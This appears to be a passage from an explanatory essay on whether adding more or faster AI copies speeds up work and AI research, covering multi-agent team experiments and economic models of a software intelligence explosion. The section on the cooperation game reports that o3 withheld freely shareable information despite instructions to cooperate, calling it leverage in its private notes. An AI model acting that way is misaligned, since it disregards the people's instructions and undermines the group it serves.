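Copies that translate separate manuals don't need to talk to each other. On a shared project, such as designing a new processor, each copy's choices affect what the others can do, so the copies spend some of their effort asking questions, explaining and fixing mismatches. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a second copy's opinion less useful.

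### Why a late project gets later

In the 1960s Fred Brooks managed the development of an operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, which ran late despite a very large staff. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he stated Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called this an outrageous oversimplification, but he gave reasons for it. Experienced programmers have to stop work to teach the newcomers. The team has to divide the job again, which wastes part of what it has already done. More people also have to keep each other informed.

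The work of keeping people informed can grow much faster than the team. A team of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If every pair needed a half-hour meeting each week, each member of a team of ten would spend four and a half hours a week in meetings. In a team of a hundred, each would spend almost 50 hours, leaving no time for other work in a normal working week.

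Neil Gunther, who studies the performance of computer systems, added this cost to Amdahl's law in the 1990s. In his scalability law, *n* workers finish a job faster than one worker by a factor of

*n* / (1 + α(*n* − 1) + β*n*(*n* − 1)).

The number α measures the share of the job that workers must do one at a time, for example because they need the same file. The number β measures the work needed to keep any two workers consistent with each other. If β is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law, and extra workers always help at least a little. If β is above zero, the speed-up peaks at about √((1 − α)/β) workers and then falls. The table uses made-up values, α = 0.02 and β = 0.0005.

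| Workers | Pairs | Speed-up under Amdahl's law | Speed-up under Gunther's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| 44 | 946 | 24 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 34 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 48 | 1.9 |

With these values, each worker spends only 0.05% of the time one person would need for the whole job on communicating with each colleague. But a thousand workers still take about half as long as one worker alone, and they spend nearly all of that time communicating.

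Large organisations can exist because they avoid most of these conversations. If a hundred workers report to one coordinator and never to each other, there are a hundred links instead of thousands, but the coordinator has to read a hundred reports and may become the bottleneck. Dividing the job well also lowers β, as it did for the programmers of Bun, whose code was already in separate files. Gunther's law therefore gives no general limit on team size. To find the limit for a particular job and way of organising it, someone has to measure α and β.

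### When a thousand opinions are worth ten

Suppose that 1,000 copies each estimate the cost of a bridge, and an engineer averages their answers. Errors that differ from copy to copy partly cancel out, but errors that all the copies share remain. Let σ² be the variance of one copy's error, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. The variance of the average is then

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

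The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that *n* correlated ones are worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

At a correlation of *r* = 0.1, a thousand copies are equivalent to about ten independent estimators, and so are a million, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/*r*. Halving the correlation to 0.05 would raise this limit to 20.

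The same formula applies to people, since engineers who learned from the same textbooks also share some errors. But copies of one model share all their training and differ only in their instructions, the information they see and the randomness in how they choose each word. Their errors could easily be more correlated than those of people in the same profession.

The formula concerns the accuracy of a combined judgment, not the number of manuals that a thousand copies can translate.

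### Small teams against single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams of up to four in 260 configurations, which combined nine models from three companies with six sets of tasks and five ways of organising the work. In some teams a lead agent divided up the job, in others the agents debated, and in the loosest kind a program joined together what each had written. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps. The table shows how the average score changed, relative to a single agent, with the worst and best kinds of team.

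| Tasks | Single agent's score | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They gained most in finance, where one agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third looked at its operations. In Minecraft, the steps depended on each other. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent and an inventory check to another, although all the agents could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

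Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is rough, because the statistical model behind it predicted little more than a third of the variation in new data. A team had no more steps than an individual, so the experiment also measured how best to divide a fixed amount of effort, whereas someone who adds copies usually adds effort too.

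In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) timed one to five copies of a model writing a program in 20 parts, and varied how many parts depended on earlier ones. Under Amdahl's law, five copies could be at most 3.6 times as fast as one on the most divisible version and 1.2 times as fast on the least divisible.

When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the median speed-up was 1.36. Teams gained more on divisible programs, as the law predicts, though with two of the three models they fell short of its limit. When the copies chose their own parts, the median speed-up was 0.88, so the median team was slower than one copy. Copies edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work and started parts before the ones they relied on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Larger self-organised teams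 sent more messages and used more computing power but were no faster.

Fixed assignments also had a drawback, though a smaller one. The team had to wait for its slowest member, whereas copies that chose their own work could take over what a slow copy had not finished.

Discussion among copies can also make answers worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had up to eight copies of one model discuss exam questions for three rounds before the first copy gave the answer. Each copy read everything the others had written, so doubling the number of copies roughly quadrupled the total reading. As the group grew, accuracy typically rose and then fell with large models, but only fell with small ones.

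The evidence that adding copies raises accuracy at first is weaker than the evidence that adding more eventually lowers it. On abstract algebra, one model scored 61% with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. But each score came from 17 questions asked three times, so the drop from four copies to eight was only 4 answers out of 51. Other drops were too large to dismiss this way. On logical reasoning, another model's accuracy fell by 27 percentage points between one copy and eight. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long discussions better.

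### Copies that don't help each other

The simplest kind of cooperation is to answer a colleague's question when doing so has no downside. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests this with a game. Ten copies of one model each held some of 100 pieces of information, and each needed four particular pieces to complete a task. A public list showed who held what. The copies could send as many pieces as they liked without losing them, and were instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always asking for information, answering requests and submitting finished tasks.

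Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many. OpenAI's o3 completed 17%, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. When the researchers made the game answer every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it had understood the game. In its private notes, o3 often described information as leverage or a bargaining chip, although there was nothing to bargain for.

Giving the sender a tenth of a task's value for each piece nearly tripled o3's output, and spelling out the best strategy doubled GPT-5-mini's. Cooperation among copies therefore depends on training and instructions, and identical weights do not guarantee it.

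Yadav and colleagues also doubled the number of copies to 20, which raised the simple program's output to 400 tasks. Six of the eight models completed a smaller share of what was possible than they had with 10 copies.

| Model | Share of possible tasks with 10 copies | Share with 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 20% |
| o3 | 17% | 18% |

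DeepSeek-R1's total output fell slightly even though twice as many copies were working. The paper reports a much steeper loss for most models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%. But the paper appears to calculate efficiency differently for the two group sizes, so the shares in the table are a better comparison. They suggest that larger groups wasted more of their potential, though only modestly more for the best model.

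### Where extra coding agents help

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) studied more recent models on a harder task. An agent received a working program and its manual, but not its source code, and had to write a program that behaved the same way. The 200 programs ranged from small utilities to the video tool FFmpeg. In the teams, a lead agent assigned subtasks to workers and combined their results.

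Teams of four or five workers running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than a single agent running the same model, but they cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. The extra workers improved the program but delayed it, contrary to the usual argument that more workers will finish the same program sooner.

The workers' tasks mattered more than their number. When workers only explored the original program and planned, and the lead wrote and tested all the code, the team cost half as much as one that shared out every stage and scored just as well. The researchers then fixed the number of workers at 2, 4, 8 or 16 and gave them a cheaper model. With two planners, the team scored 3.2% above a single agent, and with 16 it scored 7.1% above. Adding code-writers or testers stopped helping after four.

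This seems to be because each planner could investigate a different part of the program's behaviour and find something new. Extra code-writers split the program into more files, which the lead then had to fit together. On another benchmark, where agents received an outline of the program in advance, help with writing code was more useful than help with planning. The results for fixed team sizes come from one run each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast fits the principle that workers add most when their tasks are separate.

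When Samway and colleagues let agents message each other during the work, scores did not clearly change for teams using the two stronger models, and fell for teams using the weakest. Most messages were progress reports to the lead agent, which was going to receive the results anyway.

### One hundred agents, divided up

The fullest evidence on larger numbers of agents comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They ran more than 8,000 agents on 12 long tasks, such as proving theorems in Lean, speeding up programs for graphics chips and finding the source of groundwater pollution from well measurements. Most of the agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. Each agent worked for 12 hours on most tasks, and an automatic scorer picked the best result.

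A developer with 100 agents could let them all work alone, put them all in one team, or form several teams with no information about each other. Each team had a shared noticeboard where members could post and read notes, but no manager or assigned roles.

Adding more agents that worked alone soon helped little. The best of 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement achieved by the best of about 100, depending on the task, and the best of 50 achieved at least 81%. Ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The table shows results for five of the tasks. Each task has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

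| Task | Best of 10 lone agents | One team of ten | Best of 100 lone agents | Best of ten teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Source of pollution | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Classifying points in a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Placing advertisements on a grid | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Speeding up a language model's output | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |

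Sharing helped most with the proofs, where a lone agent rarely got far, and least where lone agents already came close to the best score anyone achieved, as with the advertisements. In the last task, nearly every attempt failed, so the agents had little useful to share.

Wang and colleagues explain the results with a simple model. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of *N* independent attempts then has an expected score of

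μ + σ*a*,

where *a* depends only on *N*. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On the network task, a lone agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of a hundred should score about 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1. The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1.

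Going from ten attempts to a hundred thus adds less than one standard deviation, while working together raised the average by more than two. The model correctly predicted whether the teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. It failed on tasks where scores did not follow a bell curve, for example because many attempts had crashed.

A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it can expect no more than its own average. When the researchers tried such teams on four tasks, scores fell on all four as the team grew from 64 members to 100, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On a task of mapping rock from gravity measurements, one team of 100 scored 27.5, the best of 100 agents working alone scored 33.1, and ten teams of ten scored 34.6. Teams of ten did best on three of the four tasks. On the network task, two teams of 50 did best, and both got the maximum score.

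Copying probably explains much of the decline. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Agents also agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. Communication made the members better but also more alike, which raises *r* in the correlation formula. In a team of ten, the improvement usually outweighed the loss from similarity. Keeping the teams apart stopped one early idea from spreading to all 100 agents.

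These results have several limits. The researchers ran each size of large team only one to five times. In teams of 64 and 100, the noticeboard listed only the newest posts and those an agent had not yet read, so a better noticeboard might have moved the peak higher. On tasks without an automatic scorer, someone would also have to decide which team had won. When the researchers repeated eight tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the teams clearly led on only three. If single agents keep improving, teams may have less to add on tasks like these, though harder tasks could restore their advantage.

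Extra working time, which is what greater speed provides, added almost nothing on the paper's network task, where lone agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. On the proofs, one agent with GPT-5.6 Sol beat an average team of ten with the small model. But eight of those teams could be run for the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and the best team scored 52.0, against 47.9 for the best single agent. Having more agents made up for their lower ability, but only with the right organisation, since 100 small-model agents working alone reached 19.0.

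Whether managers help is still unsettled. Wang and colleagues tested teams that had no noticeboard and a manager who assigned all the work, and on three tasks these teams did worse than lone agents. But Kim and colleagues found that teams with a lead did best in finance, and Samway and colleagues found that such teams beat single agents. Wang and colleagues set a harder test, because they compared each team with an equal number of agents working alone. The workers in their teams also had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through the manager.

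### Human teams

People face the same trade-off between learning from each other and thinking differently. In a 2018 experiment, Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer asked groups of three to solve travelling-salesman problems. Groups whose members always saw each other's routes had better average solutions but found the best route less often than groups whose members never did. Groups whose members saw each other's routes only occasionally did well on both measures. Wang and colleagues kept their teams separate, so occasional contact between teams might improve on their results.

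Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans studied team size on a much larger scale in 2019, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They called a paper disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the work it drew on. Small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. But large teams take on different projects. The first detection of gravitational waves, for example, confirmed a century-old prediction and involved about a thousand people. A team of three could not have done it. Papers with long reference lists also tend to score lower on this measure, because later authors have more chances to cite something on the list. So splitting up a large laboratory would not necessarily make its members more original.

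Psychologists disagree about whether groups have a general intelligence of their own. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for more than 40% of the variation. That factor was only weakly related to how intelligent the members were, and more closely related to how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they shared the conversation. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people and found instead that individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. In 2021, Woolley and other researchers analyzed 22 studies, again found a general factor, and concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill.

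If Woolley is right, developers could gain a lot by organising copies better, but they should mainly improve each copy if Bates and Gupta are right. The AI experiments don't settle this either. In Yadav and colleagues' game, a model's general ability did not predict how well ten copies of it did together. In Samway and colleagues' experiments, teams with a more capable lead scored higher even when the workers stayed the same.

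### What copies can do that people cannot

Someone who expects large gains from adding copies can reply that Brooks wrote about people, and that copies avoid many of the problems he described. This reply is best supported for training new staff, since a new copy needs only a briefing on the job, as with Bun. A developer can also duplicate a copy in the middle of a project, with everything it has read so far. The duplicate needs no briefing, but it inherits the original's plan and mistakes, so the two are less useful as checks on each other.

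Experiments partly support the reply that copies can share their work immediately. The noticeboards spread discoveries within minutes and raised the average score of a team of ten on every task. But immediate access to the same files also let Mieczkowski and colleagues' copies overwrite each other's work, and the extra messages in Samway and colleagues' teams achieved nothing. None of these experiments tested the closer form of sharing that Genewein and colleagues suggest, in which copies pool changes to their parameters.

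Greater diversity among copies is still mostly expected rather than achieved. Li and colleagues gave each copy its own personality, beliefs and area of expertise. Removing these changed the scores but not their pattern of rise and fall, so assigning copies different roles does not seem to be enough. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which mixing different models improved accuracy. Mixing models is more promising, but it gives up the convenience of copying a single system. If developers could train copies to make different mistakes without making them less able, the gain could be very large. With a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the combined judgment of a thousand copies is worth at most 10 independent opinions. Lowering the correlation to 0.01 would raise that limit to about 91.

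Developers could also train models to work in teams. Samway and colleagues leave open whether larger models will learn to coordinate without such training. Yadav and colleagues found no link between ability and cooperation, which is a reason to doubt that they will, but a weak one because the study covered only eight models from 2025 and one game.

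## How far more and faster researchers speed up research

The experiments with agent teams lasted hours and gave the agents a fixed goal, whereas a research field has no fixed goal and its problems get harder as people solve the easier ones. Economists estimate what millions of fast copies would do for a whole field by extending a formula they first used for human researchers. Much of this work concerns AI research, because copies that improved AI would also improve or multiply themselves.

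### The research production function

Let *N* be the number of researchers in a field and *A* its level of technology. In AI, *A* could measure how much a developer achieves with a given amount of computing power. The research production function, in a form that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, is

pace of progress = *c* × *N*^λ × *A*^(−β).

The pace is the yearly percentage growth of *A*, and *c* is a constant. The parallelization exponent, λ, was 0.37 in Tom Davidson's example. Economists usually assume it is below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast once technology has doubled.

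The value of λ matters a great deal when the number of researchers rises by a large factor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million top researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. If those 20 million replaced 5,000 people, the number of researchers would rise 4,000-fold. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

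| Parallelization exponent λ | Speed-up from 4,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12 times |
| 0.5 | 63 times |
| 0.7 | 332 times |

If everyone in a field worked ten times as fast, and their equipment kept up, they would do ten years of ordinary research each year. Speed therefore multiplies the pace of research directly, while the number of researchers is first raised to the power λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a developer can run either a million copies at human speed or 10,000 copies at a hundred times human speed. The million copies would progress 1,000 times as fast as one human researcher, and the 10,000 fast copies 10,000 times as fast.

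In AI research, however, faster researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to run. Researchers test most ideas by training models, and a chip takes just as long to train a model for a fast researcher as for a slow one.

### Three companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who both forecast AI progress, compare three imaginary companies that try to improve AI algorithms, instead of using a formula. The companies use H100s, chips that Nvidia makes for AI work.

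| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median of a leading AI company | Usual mix after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

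NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future, and AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. AutomatedCorp's AI copies think 50 times faster than people, so they experience 50 years in one calendar year. The company still has 10 million chips, but in each year the copies experience, those chips do only as much work as 200,000 would do in a calendar year.

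Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp brings the same 50-fold increase in time and a larger increase in staff, so they expect it to speed up progress at least tenfold too, with a best guess of about 20-fold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp hardly faster, has to explain why the returns to more time and staff would fall sharply at the level of today's companies.

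They allow for crowding by making the first increase in staff much smaller than the second. Going from 800 people to 4,000 with λ at 0.7 multiplies the pace by 5^0.7, and going from 4,000 to 200,000 with λ at 0.3 multiplies it by 50^0.3, both about 3. With the 50-fold difference in time, the factor from the research production function would be about 150 for each step, even without a difference in ability. Their estimate of 10 to 20 is much lower, which makes sense because total computing power stays the same and the formula doesn't include it.

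Greenblatt and Lifland defend the symmetry between the two steps by imagining aliens who have as much computing power as people but think 50 times more slowly, and whose researchers are only as good as the median human one. When these aliens imagine having faster and better researchers, they are imagining roughly what human companies already have. If SlowCorp really would be ten times slower than NormalCorp, an alien who expected little from the change would be wrong. Greenblatt and Lifland see no general reason to think that people are in a different position. Showing that they are would require specific evidence, such as experiments that vary the amount of labour.

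The two steps differ in several ways. People spend much of a week getting started, so SlowCorp may do worse than its share of time suggests, though giving it two weeks would partly correct for this. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp gains many more people at the top level but nobody above it. If a few outstanding people matter most, losing them slows research more than adding others at their level speeds it up. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the copies think differently enough to find the best ideas, which copies of today's models probably don't.

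The most serious difference is in computing power per researcher. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, NormalCorp has 2,500, and AutomatedCorp's copies have the equivalent of one each. Each researcher's share falls by a factor of 250 from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and by a factor of 2,500 from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that, with the better algorithms of that time, training a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might take 100 chips for a week. To run that one experiment, about 100 copies would have to pool their chips for what felt to them like a week.

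A shortage of this kind could break the symmetry. Suppose labour and computing are equally important in research and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, so neither easily replaces the other. Dividing labour by 150 would then make research about 75 times slower, but multiplying it by 150 would make research only twice as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the usual water ruins the crop but a hundred times as much hardly helps. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing power it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. If research worked well only with a narrow range of chips per researcher, that growth should have pushed it out of the range long ago.

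A reader replied that research may be limited by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which has not grown in the same way. Tests on models like GPT-2, from 2019, might never have led to methods such as training models to reason, because those models were too weak to benefit. The response was that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller models and run many experiments close to their size. Using a thousand times less training compute might set it back by a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which it would make up in two to five months at 10 to 20 times the normal pace. The reader agreed that this strategy was plausible.

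Comparing the three companies is a good test of whether someone's beliefs are consistent. But the figure of 10 to 20 depends on how well extra thinking can replace scarce chips, which the comparison does not measure.

### When progress feeds on itself

If automation speeds up AI research tenfold, the pace could later fall as ideas get harder to find, or keep rising as better software lets the developer run more or better copies of its AI systems. If it keeps rising without new chips or more human researchers, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

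Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the difference with an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

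If the second doubling instead requires three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If every doubling requires 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each takes three-quarters as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

An explosion requires each doubling of software to take fewer than twice as many papers as the last. Researchers express this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In the research production function, *r* is λ/β if the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to *A*.

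Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. The estimates are uncertain, and for two of the subfields the 90% interval extends well below 1. They also come from years in which computing power grew quickly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have needed the extra chips, so *r* could be lower if the number of chips were fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training, and including these could raise *r*.

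Chan and colleagues use the average of the central estimates to calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months after full automation. The calculation uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to reconcile with crowding. If λ were 0.7 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold rise would take about 32 months. *r* determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but λ also affects how soon the acceleration would be noticeable.

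The 17-month figure assumes that progress starts at today's pace, with no jump when the copies first take over. If Greenblatt and Lifland are right about AutomatedCorp, progress would be at least ten times as fast almost immediately. In 2025, Davidson and Eth, who are also among Chan's co-authors, guessed that the jump would be smaller, with the efficiency of AI software going from doubling about every six months to doubling every month or two.

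### A ceiling on useful researchers

The research production function puts no upper limit on the pace of research. If λ is 0.3, a developer could make progress a million times faster by hiring 10^20 times as many researchers. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026), he points out that a company that doubles everything in its factory can always make the same products twice. But two research teams that make the same discovery have achieved little more than one.

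He imagines engineers trying to lower the cost of making robots in a factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulation of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but they would have to build the simulation first.

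Trammell calls tools like the simulation "parallelization technology". In his model, useful research effort equals the effort available or the amount that current technology can absorb, whichever is smaller. His example in AI is Anthropic's software for agent teams, which lets one project use more computing power at once. He thinks human research has usually been short of researchers rather than ways to use them, so the limit on how much effort technology can absorb has rarely mattered. It could start to matter if the number of copies suddenly exploded.

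The outcome then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. Trammell distinguishes three cases, which Forethought's example can illustrate if we assume that each doubling of efficiency still takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last and that the number of copies starts at the ceiling.

| Growth of the ceiling with each doubling of efficiency | Months for the first three doublings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
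| 2 times or more | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Explosion within 8 months |
| 1.6 times | 2, 1.9, 1.8 | Explosion within 32 months |
| 1.5 times | 2, 2, 2 | Steady growth without acceleration |

The ceiling matters much less if it starts far above the number of copies. Suppose it grows by a factor of 1.5 with each doubling of efficiency, as in the last row, but starts a thousand times higher. The copies would not reach it until efficiency had doubled about 24 times, a nearly 17-million-fold improvement. Trammell expects the change from people to AI to raise the ceiling sharply once, because copies are easier to train and coordinate than people.

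He gives two reasons why the ceiling would still be finite. First, training runs contain long chains of calculations that must happen in order, so more chips allow more runs but do not shorten any one of them. Second, researchers have to divide up promising directions, learn from each other's results and combine them. Even with unlimited chips, a developer could not skip this work by trying every possible model. If a model had ten trillion parameters and each could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, too many to store, let alone test.

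Trammell's argument is about the number of researchers, but he also lists other ways automation could speed up research. Copies could become better at choosing what to try, and developers could eventually make them more varied than a human team. He remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Nobody has measured how far adding researchers can speed up research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model used for tests, more efficiently. Each group would work for the same short period, because over several years it is hard to tell whether researchers are getting in each other's way or running out of easy ideas. The results would show at what size additional agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools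 raise that number. The experiments with up to a hundred agents partly follow this design, but they provide little evidence about a workforce of millions.

### More copies or more capable copies

The formula also treats researchers as interchangeable, which would mean that enough first-year students could replace a leading researcher. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research institute GovAI avoids this assumption by dividing AI research into tasks.

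In his model, AI can do some of the tasks and people must do the rest. More efficient AI does more work with the same chips on the tasks it can already do, which amounts to adding researchers. More capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks. The tasks are weak links in Jones and Tonetti's sense, because more work on some cannot fully replace work on the others.

If AI can do a share α of the tasks, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and *L* is the number of human researchers, then research effort can never exceed

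*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

even with unlimited copies. It also can't exceed the combined number of people and copies, counting each copy by how much it gets done. The table uses Tadepalli's central value of σ, 0.61, and gives research effort as a multiple of what the people would achieve alone.

| Share of tasks that AI can do | 10 copies per person | 1,000 copies per person | Unlimited copies |
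|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 | 134,000 |

In the top row, almost all the gain comes from the first ten copies, because after that the bottleneck is the half of the tasks that people still do. In the first column, raising AI's share from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because ten copies are too few to cover more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough.

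Tadepalli calculates a return for each, similar to *r*, and both must be above 1. To estimate the return for efficiency, he compares how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run or train at a fixed level of performance with how quickly the research workforce grows. His central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to sustain progress.

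Tadepalli estimates capability using time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Since 2023 the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software rather than extra computing power. He infers from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a capability return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

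Tadepalli then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. The return was above 1 for capability in 85% of the draws, for efficiency in 56%, and for both in 49%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, much of which is poor. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80% of the draws.

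The rate at which AI becomes more efficient contributes most to the uncertainty. No draws lead to an explosion when this rate is in the slowest fifth of the assumed range, and 85% do when it is in the fastest fifth. One of his sources implies that better algorithms alone cut the cost of running a model of a given ability about 3.2-fold each year. Another finds that, excluding improvements that help mainly at large scale, training efficiency grew only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023.

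The model only partly solves the problem of the students. Within a single task, it counts an AI that does outstanding work the same as many cheap copies that do adequate work. That is reasonable for fixing bugs but questionable for choosing a research direction, where a superb choice may be worth more than any number of ordinary ones. The model also always leaves some tasks to people, so it does not cover fully automated research. Most importantly, it includes the chips that run the copies but not the chips they would need for their experiments.

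### Chips for experiments

Experiments use most of the computing power in AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and the other 90% went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

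Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the paper's authors, have tried to measure whether AI companies can replace computing power with labour by comparing how companies changed their mix of researchers and chips as relative prices changed. If companies hire many more people when chips become relatively expensive, the two are good substitutes. They and their co-authors now call the findings inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible.

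Suppose that testing a new idea takes 1% of the computing power of the largest training run. A developer with a fixed number of chips can then run 100 tests with the computing power of one such run. Better algorithms make the tests more informative, but they also make the largest model better, so testing the next idea again takes 1% of the computing power of the largest run. A million copies could think of far more ideas, but the developer could still test only 100 of them for each training run it gave up.

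If tests can stay the same size, better algorithms let the developer run more and more of them on the same chips. Forethought considers this plausible because past improvements in algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models by extrapolating from very small ones. But some methods, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only at large scale, so a small test may miss them.

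Such methods create another difficulty for a developer with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which computing power limits how much algorithms can help. Copies could then invent brilliant algorithms that would be useless until somebody built more data centres. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have expected more chips every year and so found methods suited to large scale, whereas copies with a fixed supply might look for different ones. If so, past progress is a poor guide to what the copies could achieve.

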